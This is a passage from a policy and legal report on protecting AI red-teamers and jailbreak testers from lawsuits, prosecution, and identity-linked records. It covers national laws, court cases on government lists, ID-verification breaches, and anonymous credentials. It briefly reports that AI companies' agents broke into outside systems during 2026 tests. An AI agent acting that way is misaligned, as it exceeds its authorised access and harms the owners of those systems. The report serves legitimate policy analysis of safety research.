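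The legal safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues propose covers only civil claims, so protection from criminal charges has to come mainly from governments. The safe harbor might still help in a criminal case, because a company that had published its consent could hardly testify that the test was unauthorised.

#### The US Justice Department's policy

The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers covers only charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. State prosecutors can still charge researchers under state computer crime laws, and federal prosecutors can still use other statutes.

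A defendant could not rely on the policy in court either. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* quotes the department's warning that the policy creates no right "enforceable at law". If a prosecutor ignored the policy, the researcher could complain to the department but could not ask a judge to dismiss the case on that ground.

The policy may also leave out much AI safety work, because it protects the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Extracting another customer's data from a chatbot clearly counts, but showing that the chatbot gives worse medical advice to women might not. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI. The company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that the wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" and presented HackerOne's framework as a way to make progress without further guidance.

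The policy is awkward for a researcher who fears an identity-linked record, because it gives investigators a reason to read her prompts. A prosecutor can't tell whether she acted in good faith without learning what she did and why. The policy may save her from a charge, but only after investigators have read the prompts.

#### The UK's proposed defence

In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime and contains no defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis promised to change this. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying of researchers, "We shouldn't be shutting these people out". The government announced the reform in May 2026.

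The details disappointed people whom officials had briefed. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems. A researcher would have to stop as soon as she identified a flaw, so she could not confirm that it was real or assess how serious it was. System owners routinely ask for that proof before they act.

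Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, a professional body, would qualify. Officials said about 300 people held the accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector. More people could seek it once it carried legal protection, but the rule would still exclude foreign researchers, and hobbyists may not be able to afford accreditation or meet its requirements.

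These people would also have to do the tests themselves rather than direct junior colleagues, and the proposal did not settle whether they could use an AI agent. That is a serious gap when software does so much of the testing. The defence would also offer little to someone who tests what a chatbot will say, because a jailbreak is not a scan.

The government reportedly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and that none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for reform, wants a defence that depends on the public interest. The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal, so the final version may be wider.

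#### Portugal, Germany and Latvia

Portugal already protects security research based on what people do instead of whether they are on a list. Since December 2025, its cybercrime law has exempted people from punishment if they look for flaws to improve security and do no more than necessary. They may not profit beyond their normal pay, and within ten days of the flaw being fixed, they must delete any data they obtained. The law also rules out methods such as phishing and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access. A court might have to decide whether talking a chatbot out of its safeguards counts as social engineering.

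To be protected from prosecution, a researcher in Portugal must also report the flaw immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. This is a reasonable condition for someone who planned to report anyway, but a researcher who mainly fears ending up in a government file would have to tell a public authority what she did.

Germany has debated a similar change for longer. In November 2024, its Justice Ministry proposed that accessing a computer system should not count as unauthorised if the person intended to find and report a flaw and the access was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed that month, and parliament never passed the proposal. In August 2026, the German Informatics Society was still pressing for reform.

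The society's white paper, by Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026), in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, also examines trade-secret and copyright law, where researchers need protection too. In July 2026, a US federal judge ordered the deletion of published research on breaking into iPhones, on the ground that it revealed trade secrets. An exemption from anti-hacking law would not have prevented the order.

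A government can also share a report more widely than the researcher intended. A German draft reform from the same summer would require the federal cybersecurity agency to pass unfixed flaws to the foreign intelligence service. The agency would not necessarily pass on the researcher's name, but she might hesitate to report a flaw that spies could use before it was fixed.

Latvia opened a draft safe harbor for comment in August 2026. Protection would depend on the outcome of the research rather than the researcher's intent. Under such a rule, researchers don't have to prove what they were thinking, but they bear the risk of accidents, since a careful test that goes wrong may have the same outcome as a reckless one.

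#### Authorised testing for abuse images

None of these measures would make it safe to test whether an image generator produces sexual images of children, because the output itself is illegal. Longpre and colleagues recommended that governments create safe harbors for such testing, in statute if necessary. In November 2025, the UK government proposed one in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The amendment would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to check models without committing an offence. It would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

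The UK scheme would remove the criminal risk that has kept legitimate testers from probing these safeguards, but only for organisations the government approved. An independent researcher who ran the same test at home would still commit a crime. The government would therefore have to know who the testers are. The argument for this is strong here because the images are harmful in themselves and a false claim to be a researcher is the obvious excuse for someone caught with them.

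### Objections to safe harbors

#### Criminals could pose as researchers

If OpenAI found forty jailbreak attempts in a scammer's log, he could claim that he was testing its safeguards. Longpre and colleagues answer that he would have to show that he followed the rules, including the duty to report what he found. Reporting it quickly would help the company block the jailbreak he wanted to use.

Requiring researchers to report the jailbreaks they find discourages attackers from passing off abuse as research, but an attacker could get around this by reporting one jailbreak that has almost stopped working while using a better one on his victims. The company would then have to compare his report with the rest of his log. A safe harbor that covers only the reported tests, and leaves him liable for everything else, would limit the damage.

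Klyman and colleagues make the stronger claim that "safety testing does not entail additional safety risks", because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. They are right that secrecy offers poor protection against a capable state. But many criminals are less capable, and some will copy a jailbreak that a researcher published too early. Confidentiality rules reduce this risk but do not remove it.

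Impostors can abuse a promise to protect researchers' accounts more easily than a promise not to sue. A lawsuit can wait until both sides have presented their evidence, but a company may need to close a dangerous account within minutes. Requiring a hearing first would give impostors more time, while banning first means that honest researchers lose their accounts until the company reviews the ban. Wrongly banning a researcher is usually easier to repair than leaving an impostor active, so quick bans with quick appeals are better for most kinds of misuse. Advance approval would still be useful for long projects that an interruption could ruin.

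#### Good faith is hard to prove

A researcher who reports a serious flaw has good evidence of her purpose. Much of the work, though, consists of useful tests that find nothing and leave her with no report to show. She might still have written a plan beforehand, kept notes or told a supervisor, but a student working alone may have done none of this.

Longpre and colleagues outline a process for researchers to register their projects with the company before they start. A dated plan would be strong evidence of good faith in a dispute, and it would help most when the test found nothing. Registering also lets the company know in advance which account to watch or treat differently.

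Even well-intentioned tests can cause accidents. In 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems during tests. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) blames the companies for neglecting basic precautions and monitoring their tests so poorly that they noticed most of the incidents long afterwards. The earlier *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) urges legislators to focus on these demonstrated risks and close the gaps in existing law that let companies take unreasonable chances with public security.

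A safe harbor can fit with that approach if it requires care as well as good motives. It would protect a tester who kept her experiment isolated, but a careless tester, even a large AI company, could still face a claim. A company could better isolate and monitor its own experiments without collecting its customers' passports.

#### Qualifying may require registration

The easiest way to separate researchers from criminals is to keep a list of researchers. The British defence would rely on a professional register, the British scheme for abuse images on ministers' approval, and trusted access on the AI company's own checks. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, objects that such limits "criminalise the individual, not the act".

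Researchers on an approved list know before they start that they qualify for the safe harbor. Everyone else may be worse off than before, because once an official route exists, a prosecutor or a company can ask why an honest researcher did not use it. The Register of Copyrights had a similar concern about the AI exemption.

A safe harbor that depends on how people do research, rather than who they are, needs no list of approved researchers. Longpre and colleagues took this idea from an earlier proposal for research on social media. A tester could then work under a pseudonym and identify herself only if she needed the protection. She would lose that option if she had to show a passport to open the account, so identity checks could limit even a conduct-based safe harbor to people willing to give their names. Credentials that prove someone is a researcher without naming her might restore the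 option.

disclose.io asks companies that vet researchers to define "vetted" in writing, so that those without an institutional affiliation can meet the standard. Applicants could then judge beforehand whether applying was worthwhile, though companies would still know just as much about them.

### Limits on a government's use of the record

These protections differ in whom they bind and in how much contact with a government they require:

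| Protection | Who has to honour it | What it covers | Effect on a government's use of identity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal by Longpre and colleagues | Companies that adopt it | Lawsuits and bans | No limit |
| HackerOne's AI framework | Companies that adopt it, for their own systems | Lawsuits and some terms of service | No limit |
| US Justice Department policy | Federal prosecutors | CFAA charges | No limit; prosecutors may need the log to apply it |
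| Proposed UK defence | UK courts | Convictions for some scanning | No known limit; requires professional accreditation |
| Portuguese law | Portuguese courts and prosecutors | Punishment for some computer crimes | Requires a report to a public authority |
| UK scheme for abuse images | UK courts and prosecutors | Offences committed during approved tests | The government approves the testers |

The bug bounty terms of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, come closer to what a tester who fears the authorities would want. GitHub promises not to notify law enforcement about accidental or good-faith breaches of its policy. It also gives a researcher's name or contact details to a third party only with her written permission. AI companies that adopted these terms could no longer report good-faith testers on their own initiative. They would still have to comply with warrants and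 make reports that the law requires, such as those about child abuse images.

A safe harbor may also mean that companies have to report fewer tests to regulators. When a tester reaches other people's data, privacy law may treat the access as a breach that the company must report. HackerOne argues that a clear statement of authorisation may help the company show that good-faith research was not a reportable breach. The law on this is uncertain, and the benefit would not extend to ordinary jailbreaks, which expose nobody's data.

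Protection from lawsuits and charges may not change a researcher's decision. In the earlier example, a yearly risk of 0.5% gave the researcher an expected cost of about $4,890 over ten years. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of that risk came from lawsuits, bans and prosecution, and the other 0.3 from officials who might use the record in a visa decision or a background check. A safe harbor that eliminated the first part would cut her expected cost to about $2,960, still more than the $1,500 the test is worth to her. The split is illustrative, and the second part may be close to zero for a citizen who never needs a visa or a security clearance.

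To address that remaining risk, a law would have to restrict the record of a researcher's tests. It could bar agencies from using good-faith tests against the person who ran them, stop agencies from sharing the record for other purposes, or set a date for its deletion. The 2024 proposal sets no such limits, even for companies. It doesn't require a company to delete its log of a researcher's tests, although it requires the researcher to delete any of other people's data she comes across.

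disclose.io has proposed one sentence for state AI laws that touches on the creation of records. It would say that nothing in the law requires a developer to "restrict, refuse or monitor" good-faith security research on systems that the user has permission to test. A company could still monitor the research if it wanted to. But its lawyers could no longer cite that law as the reason, and an auditor who asked why the company kept so little data on security researchers would have an answer in the statute.

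## How courts treat government lists of readers, members and donors

Legislatures can limit how agencies use records of a researcher's tests, and a constitution may bar the government from collecting those records at all. The US Supreme Court has blocked government demands for the names of a civil rights group's members and a charity's donors. But it has rejected lawsuits from people who claimed only that the government might be watching them.

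None of those cases involved AI. To see how they might apply to it, suppose Congress required AI companies to send the Commerce Department the name of every user granted advanced cyber capabilities, such as the help with exploits that Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations. The department would keep a register of the names but would not receive any prompts. No such law exists, and no court appears to have ruled on anything like it.

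### Members of the NAACP

In 1956, Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, from the state because it had never registered as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered it to hand over many of its records, including the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP supplied almost everything else, including the names of its officers, but the court fined it $100,000 for withholding the names of its ordinary members.

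In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the NAACP's fine for refusing to give the state its membership list. Alabama had not disputed the NAACP's evidence that members whose identities became known had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of physical coercion. The state argued that private citizens did these things, not the state. The Court answered that private citizens could act on the names only after the state had forced the NAACP to disclose them. Alabama also had little use for the list. It wanted to prove that the NAACP was doing business in the state, which the NAACP had already admitted.

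Researchers on the register could use this ruling even if they trusted the Commerce Department, for example if they feared that a criminal gang would get the list. But they would need evidence of reprisals, and most security researchers already sign their reports. The Court was also protecting people who had joined together to advance shared beliefs, and people don't do that just by using the same AI model.

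The government would have its own precedent in a 1961 case, in which the Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a law that made Communist organisations give the government their membership lists, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The majority relied on Congress's finding that these organisations were controlled by foreign powers and threatened national security. A department worried about attacks on power grids would make a similar argument.

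### Donors to charities in California

Each year, California used to make charities file a tax form that named their major donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations annually. The state said it needed the names to police fraud, and it did not intend to publish them.

Two charities refused to file their donors' names and sued. At trial, state officials testified that they rarely used the forms in audits or investigations. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, one charity found nearly 2,000 confidential forms on the attorney general's website, and its expert could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address.

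In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to strike down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The Court applied exacting scrutiny, which requires a rule that forces people to disclose their associations to serve an important government interest and be narrowly tailored to it, though it need not be the least restrictive option. The Court accepted that preventing fraud was important enough, but California could have asked for a particular charity's donors by subpoena or audit letter. The requirement was invalid even if the names stayed inside the government and some donors did not mind.

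California also argued that a targeted request might tip off a dishonest charity, which could then destroy evidence. The Court replied, in passages reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, that investigators already sent audit letters routinely at an early stage, and that a risk in some cases would not justify a "dragnet" collecting donor information from every charity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the majority had struck down the rule for all charities without requiring them to show that disclosure would actually burden their donors.

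*Bonta* is probably the best precedent for opponents of the register. AI companies already know whom they have approved, so an agency investigating a break-in could subpoena the name it needs. The government would answer that a subpoena works only once officials know which company to ask. With a register, they could check a suspect's name against every company's approvals at once, or spot a foreign agent who had given a false employer to get approved. That answer would be convincing only if officials ran such checks, rather than leaving the register unused as California did with its donor list.

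### Readers of foreign mail

The case closest to a register of AI users involved magazines held under a 1962 law. The law required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad that the Treasury judged to be "communist political propaganda". The Post Office then sent the addressee a card. Anyone who did not return the card within 20 days never received the item, and the Post Office assumed that they wanted nothing similar in future. Until March 1965, it also kept a list of people who had asked to receive such mail.

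Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, sued in 1963 instead of returning the card for a copy of the *Peking Review*. The Post Office took his lawsuit as a sign that he wanted the propaganda and stopped holding his mail, so he also asked the court to rule on the list. The lower court dismissed his case and called any harm from being listed speculative.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down, with no dissents, a law that required people to make a written request to receive mail that the government had condemned. The Court reasoned that this requirement was "almost certain to have a deterrent effect", especially on people whose jobs depended on a security clearance. Teachers without tenure might also fear for their jobs if they asked for such material.

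The reasoning fits security researchers well because many of them hold clearances or want one. Under the hypothetical law, a researcher would apply to a company rather than an official, but she would know that approval disclosed her name to the government, much as returning the card did. The 1962 law exempted mail to universities and government agencies, so the burden fell on individuals.

The holding is narrower than the reasoning, though. The Post Office had abandoned its list before the Court ruled, and the Court relied only on the requirement that recipients ask for their mail. It did not decide whether the government could keep a list of readers compiled in some other way. According to Justice William Brennan's concurring opinion, the government also disavowed any large public interest in the law, which it would not do for a law about hacking.

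The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* argues that *Lamont* established Americans' right to choose their media even when the government has labelled it dangerous. A court that accepted this reading would still have to decide whether a model that writes working exploits is more like a publication or a tool for breaking in.

### Whether a frightened researcher can sue

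A federal court will not consider whether a surveillance programme is lawful unless the person suing has standing, meaning that the programme has injured her or is about to. A chilling effect is a hard injury to prove because it consists of things she chose not to do.

After the Detroit riots of 1967, US Army intelligence began collecting information on political activity that might lead to disorder, and stored it in a computer at Fort Holabird in Maryland. Most of the information came from the news and from agents who attended public meetings. Activists sued, saying the system discouraged them from speaking. The Army later destroyed the computer records, except for one copy it kept because of the lawsuit.

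The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that the activists could not sue, because they had complained of a "subjective 'chill'" rather than a specific present or threatened harm. The Court distinguished *Lamont* and similar cases because the government's action in those cases was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory" and applied to the person suing, while the Army had not ordered the activists to do anything.

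In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to the surveillance of foreigners under Section 702 of FISA. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups said their work put them in touch with likely targets, and that some of them now avoided certain calls and emails or travelled to talk in person. They lost 5 to 4. The Court required an injury that was "certainly impending", but their messages would be intercepted only if the government targeted their contacts, chose Section 702 over its other powers, got a special court's approval, succeeded in the interception and picked up these particular conversations. The Court treated the cost of travel as self-inflicted, and noted that the law authorised surveillance without requiring it.

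Most lawsuits over the records that AI companies keep today would fail under *Clapper*. A researcher might drop a test because police could one day want her ChatGPT logs. The harm she fears depends on an agency taking an interest in her, obtaining a subpoena or warrant, and getting the data from OpenAI. Her fear may be reasonable, but the Court said a reasonable fear was not enough for standing to sue.

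The one ruling that touches on AI users' fear of surveillance also went against them. In June 2025, a ChatGPT user tried to join the copyright case against OpenAI to challenge the order to keep deleted chats, which he compared to a nationwide surveillance programme. Judge Wang refused, writing that the order made a private company keep data for a lawsuit and that courts are not law enforcement agencies. The government could use neither point to defend a register that an executive department compiled for itself.

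#### A demand for names in New Jersey

In April 2026, the Supreme Court made it easier to sue over a government demand for names. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed 28 categories of documents from First Choice, a religious non-profit that counsels pregnant women. These included the names, phone numbers, addresses and employers of everyone who had donated other than through one webpage. The state had received no complaints from the public about the group, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026).

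Lower courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered it to comply with the subpoena for its donors' names. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that such a demand does harm as soon as the government makes it, since donors may stay away and the group may tone down its advocacy while the demand is outstanding. A court order keeping the names confidential would not remove that harm. King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* points out that the Court decided only that the group could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful.

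The Court also rejected New Jersey's argument that donors could have stayed anonymous by using the exempt webpage. It said the state may not push a disfavoured group's activity into a narrow form that officials prefer. The government might similarly argue that nobody has to appear on the AI register, because researchers can download an open-weight model instead. Researchers could cite *First Choice* in reply, at least on the question of standing.

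#### Who could challenge the register

A researcher whose company had already approved her would be in a much stronger position than the *Clapper* plaintiffs. The law would require the company to send her name, so she would not have to guess whether an official would ask for it. The government could still argue that the requirement applied to the company rather than to her, and that having her name in a file did not by itself harm her.

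Someone who decided not to apply because of the register would find it harder to sue. She would have to show that she would otherwise have sought access and had a realistic chance of getting it. An independent bug hunter can't get Anthropic's Red Team Access, so a court might conclude that Anthropic's rules, not the register, kept her out.

The AI company would have the clearest right to sue, since the law would impose a duty on it. Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AG’s Subpoena Power Over Donor Information* suggests that *First Choice* may also help organisations outside the non-profit sector. In 1958 the Court let the NAACP assert its members' rights because it regarded the two as practically identical, but a software company doesn't have that relationship with its customers. The company may also prefer not to sue. Anthropic already reviews applications for its highest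 tier in collaboration with the US government, and developers have other business with the agencies they would be suing.

### Proof of age

*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned an identity check that private companies carry out. A Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, using government ID or transactional data, if more than a third of the site's content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to the Federalist Society's summary.

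The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld the law 6 to 3. It accepted that the age check burdens adults who want to see lawful material, but held that they "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". The Court regarded this burden as incidental because the state may keep the material from children. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. In 2004, the Court used a stricter test to rule against a federal law with a similar aim (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025).

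Justice Elena Kagan would have applied strict scrutiny to Texas' age-verification law for pornography sites, because the law impedes adults' access to protected speech based on the content of that speech. Howe (2025), in *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, contrasts this with the majority's description of showing proof of age as a "modest burden".

Supporters of the GUARD Act, which would require age checks for chatbots, will rely on *Paxton*. But EFF argues that the decision's reasoning covers only certain sexual material. Homework tools and customer-service bots contain little that a state may lawfully keep from teenagers, so a court could reasonably apply a stricter test to the bill.

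*Paxton* gives less support to a government that wants the names for itself. The Texas law doesn't give the state a list of visitors, and it forbids whoever checks a visitor's age from keeping identifying information. A court could follow *Paxton* and uphold the passport scan at sign-up, but still follow *Bonta* and strike down the requirement to send a copy to the Commerce Department.

### Data retention in the European Union

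European judges have given more weight to the feeling of being watched. A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The records excluded the content of messages. An Irish campaign group and thousands of Austrians challenged the rules, and national courts referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

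In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice annulled the EU's Data Retention Directive because it covered practically everybody, including people with no link to serious crime, and set no adequate limits on who could see the data. The court held that retention interfered with people's rights whether or not it had inconvenienced them. It found the interference particularly serious, partly because keeping and using people's data without telling them was likely to give them "the feeling that their private lives are the subject of constant surveillance".

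Under *Laird*, a very similar feeling is not enough even to start a case. The difference is partly procedural, since the Court of Justice was answering questions from national courts and did not apply the American test for standing. It still matters to a researcher, because in Europe she could get a ruling on whether the retention was proportionate without first proving that it had harmed her.

The Court of Justice later extended this reasoning to national laws. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it ruled that governments could not require general, indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data to fight crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed such retention for a limited time when a country faces a serious and genuine threat to national security.

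The 2020 ruling was also more lenient towards identity records. Governments may require companies to keep data on who their users are, even to fight ordinary crime, because a name and address alone don't reveal what someone said or to whom. In 2024, the full court let a French agency match the internet addresses of suspected copyright infringers to their names, provided the companies kept the different kinds of data strictly separate so that officials could not build a picture of someone's private life.

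On this approach, a European register that held only names would have a fair chance of surviving a legal challenge, while one that linked names to prompts would probably fail. But the court might treat even the bare list as sensitive, because a list of people approved for advanced cyber capabilities reveals what they work on, whereas a list of phone customers reveals almost nothing about them.

### The best case for each side

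Opponents of the American register would argue that it makes people identify themselves to the government before they can do lawful research, as in *Lamont*, and that it collects everyone's name in advance when a subpoena would be enough, as in *Bonta*. Red-teaming consists largely of writing, reading and publishing, so if the First Amendment protects a magazine that the government considers subversive, it should also protect a researcher's questions about software flaws.

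The government would reply that the register records who has access to a dangerous tool, not what anyone reads or believes. The government's best precedent would be *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a New York database of everyone who obtained certain dangerous prescription drugs. The state kept the patients' names for five years, on a computer that outsiders could not reach. The Court accepted that privacy worries would lead some people to avoid needed treatment. But doctors were still writing about 100,000 of these prescriptions a month, so the database had not cut the public off from the drugs.

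After 20 months, New York had used its patient data in only two investigations. California lost *Bonta* partly because it made so little use of its forms, but New York won because the patients claimed a general right to privacy and the Court did not apply exacting scrutiny. A ruling on the AI register may therefore depend on whether the court considers using a model to find vulnerabilities an exercise of free speech.

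Judges have barely begun to decide whether using AI counts as speech. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. However, she let the company, Character Technologies, rely on its users' right to receive speech, which would also help an AI developer challenge the register on its customers' behalf. A prompt is easier to classify as speech than an output, since a person wrote it. Running an exploit against a computer looks more like conduct, and the capabilities on the register would include both speech and conduct.

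If a court did apply exacting scrutiny, it would look at what officials did with the names. A department could defend the register as narrowly tailored if it checked the names every week against lists of known foreign agents and deleted them when access ended. It could not easily make that defense if it kept the names indefinitely and shared them with immigration officials. If the register also included prompts, the law would be much harder to defend, because the register would then show what each researcher had been investigating.

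The court would also look for evidence that honest researchers were staying away. *Bonta* suggests that opponents of the law may not need much, but *Whalen* shows that their case would suffer if applications continued at the same rate. AI companies hold those figures. A company that expected to challenge the law would benefit from starting to count applications, and asking people who abandoned them why, before the register opened.

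## Records that reveal less about researchers

By holding less data about researchers, companies can reduce the risk to them from officials and hackers. Some measures, such as deleting passport scans sooner, barely change the identity check. The strongest option, an anonymous credential, would let a company admit vetted researchers and ban those who misbehave without learning anyone's name.

### Leaks of identity data

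Firms that check IDs have repeatedly lost the data they collected. In 2025, hackers used a contractor's device to get into the customer-service system of Discord, a chat platform. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the hackers may have seen the government IDs of about 70,000 users, which the contractor used to review appeals about age. They also reached names, IP addresses and messages to support staff, but not passwords or what users had written elsewhere on Discord. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million ID photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. That would be nearly 30 photos per affected user, so at least one of the figures is probably badly wrong.

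A larger leak followed in 2026 at IDScan, which checks driving licences for businesses such as car rental firms and entertainment venues. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) reported that hackers had access to the company's systems for at least five months and that IDScan estimated they had taken the data of 13 to 15 million people. A dark-web marketplace had advertised 153 million scans, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026). Staff had made most of these scans at the door rather than through online checks, but IDScan stored them in the cloud to verify later visits, and an online service that keeps IDs runs the same risk.

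The 2026 case at Persona, which checks IDs for OpenAI and Anthropic, was much less serious. In February, researchers found about 2,500 readable files on a test website at withpersona-gov.com. The files were source maps, which turn the compressed code that runs in a browser back into readable code. Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), writes in *Post-incident review* that the site held no customer data, passwords or keys, and that Persona shut it down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the problem. This is Persona's own account, but the researchers' findings, as Gioino (2026) reports them in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, also concern code and features rather than people's ID documents.

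The code alarmed people because it listed 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that clients choose from these options. The files therefore show what the software can do, but not which checks it ran on whom. Gizmodo reported that Persona had been checking users against government watchlists, which goes further than the files show. Song denied any relationship with US immigration enforcement, but in an email that the researcher vmfunc published, he wrote that a couple of agencies were interested in using Persona to verify remote federal employees.

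The case did not settle how long Persona keeps data. Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026) reported that Persona can keep ID numbers and faces for up to three years. Persona replied that its customers control deletion. During its trial of Persona, Discord told some users that their information might be stored for up to seven days, but promised in a general statement that it would delete most IDs immediately. EFF's *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* points out that users have no way to check such promises.

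### Deletion, separation and limits on use

Keeping scans for less time reduces both the deterrent effect on researchers and the amount a thief can take. A hacker who copies everything gets the scans already in storage plus those that arrive while he has access. Suppose a firm receives the same number of scans every day and the hacker has access for 154 days, roughly the period IDScan reported. He gets about 1,250 days' worth if the firm keeps scans for three years, but about 160 days' worth, or 87% less, if it deletes them after seven days.

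The company loses little by deleting the passport image, because it can still record that the passport was genuine. But to recognise a banned user who returns, it has to keep some identifier, such as a scrambled version of the document number. A court can also order a company to stop deleting records, as happened to OpenAI in the copyright case.

Separate storage keeps identity documents in one system and prompts in another, under a random account number. In the Discord breach, hackers reached IDs but not users' ordinary messages because they had broken into only the support system. But a company that can match the two sets of data can be ordered to do so, unless a different organisation holds the names.

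Some services already offer that kind of separation. An anonymising proxy, such as DuckAI, passes a user's prompts to the AI company without her name or IP address. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, note that users have to trust the proxy not to mishandle their prompts. The AI company also loses most of the benefit of an identity check, since it can't tell a vetted researcher from the proxy's other users or ban a single user.

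A law could preserve that benefit by allowing a company to use identity data only to vet users and enforce bans, and by requiring agencies to get a warrant before seeing it. But hackers would ignore the law, and a later legislature could repeal it while the data still existed. Legal limits on use are therefore much safer when combined with a deletion date.

### Vouching by a university or non-profit

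If a university vouches for a researcher and gives her one of its API keys, as Longpre and colleagues proposed, the AI company doesn't need her passport. The university already knows who she is, so it doesn't need a new document either. To link her to her prompts, an investigator would need the prompts from the company and her name from the university.

The university's list of who uses which key is still an identity-linked record. At a public university, it might also count as a government-retained record, because the university is a public body.

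Researchers would have more choice if several organisations could vouch for them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for credentials that prove an account belongs to a real person and not an AI. It calls for several issuers, "governmental or otherwise", so that no single one controls the system. For AI testing, an independent researcher might use a professional body, and one who feared her own government might choose an organisation abroad. The AI company would have to trust each organisation.

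### How an anonymous credential works

An anonymous credential proves that someone has approved its holder without showing who she is. The cryptographer David Chaum proposed the idea in the 1980s. It resembles the wristband that a club gives to adults after checking their IDs at the door, according to *Anonymous credentials an illustrated primer* (2026). The bartender sees the wristband but not the name. A digital wristband is easy to copy, so the real system needs more steps. For an AI researcher, it could work like this:

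1. She shows a university or professional body, the issuer, who she is and what she does.
2. Her computer picks a long random number, K, and keeps it secret. The issuer signs K without seeing it, using a signing key reserved for vetted researchers. K and the signature form her credential.
3. When she opens an account, her computer sends the AI company a zero-knowledge proof. This is a calculation that convinces the company she holds a validly signed credential but reveals neither K nor the signature.
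4. Her computer also sends a pseudonym, P = F(K, company name), and proves that it used the K in her credential. F is a scrambling function that always gives the same output for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from P to K.
5. The company opens an account under P. If she abuses it, the company bans P.

She can't return under a new pseudonym, because her credential always produces the same P at that company. This works only if the issuer gives each person one credential. When she renews it, she must also prove that the new one contains the same K, or she could escape a ban by renewing.

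In the RSA version of the blind signature in step 2, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number (all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by n). Its signature on K is K^d. The researcher picks a random number r and sends the issuer K × r^e, which looks random. The issuer raises this to the power d, which gives K^d × r, and the researcher divides by r to get K^d.

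| Who | What they learn | What the credential hides from them |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Her name, her status and that she has a credential | Where she uses it and what she types |
| AI company | That P belongs to a vetted researcher, and P's prompts | Her name |
| Another AI company | A different pseudonym and its prompts | That both accounts are hers |
| Government with both sets of records | The list of approved researchers, and the prompts under each pseudonym | Which researcher typed which prompts |

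The company can still see that forty attempts came from one account, so it can look for harmful requests split into innocent-looking parts. The primer also describes a stricter system that prevents the company from linking one visit to the next. Each user must then prove at every visit that she is not behind any entry on the ban list. That might work for a short list of banned researchers, but not for the millions of accounts that Anthropic bans.

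### Where the anonymity can fail

A well-designed credential protects the researcher even if the issuer and the AI company share their records, although they may still be able to match her to her account by timing. If the issuer signs one credential on Tuesday morning and a new account appears ten minutes later, the account is probably hers. She can avoid this by waiting before she uses the credential.

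Researchers are easier to identify when fewer people hold the same credential. If 300 people hold a credential and an account's prompts reveal two unrelated facts about its owner, each true of one holder in ten, only about three people will match both. If the credential comes from a university with four AI testers, the search starts with just those four. A zero-knowledge proof can help by showing that one of fifty universities signed the credential without revealing which.

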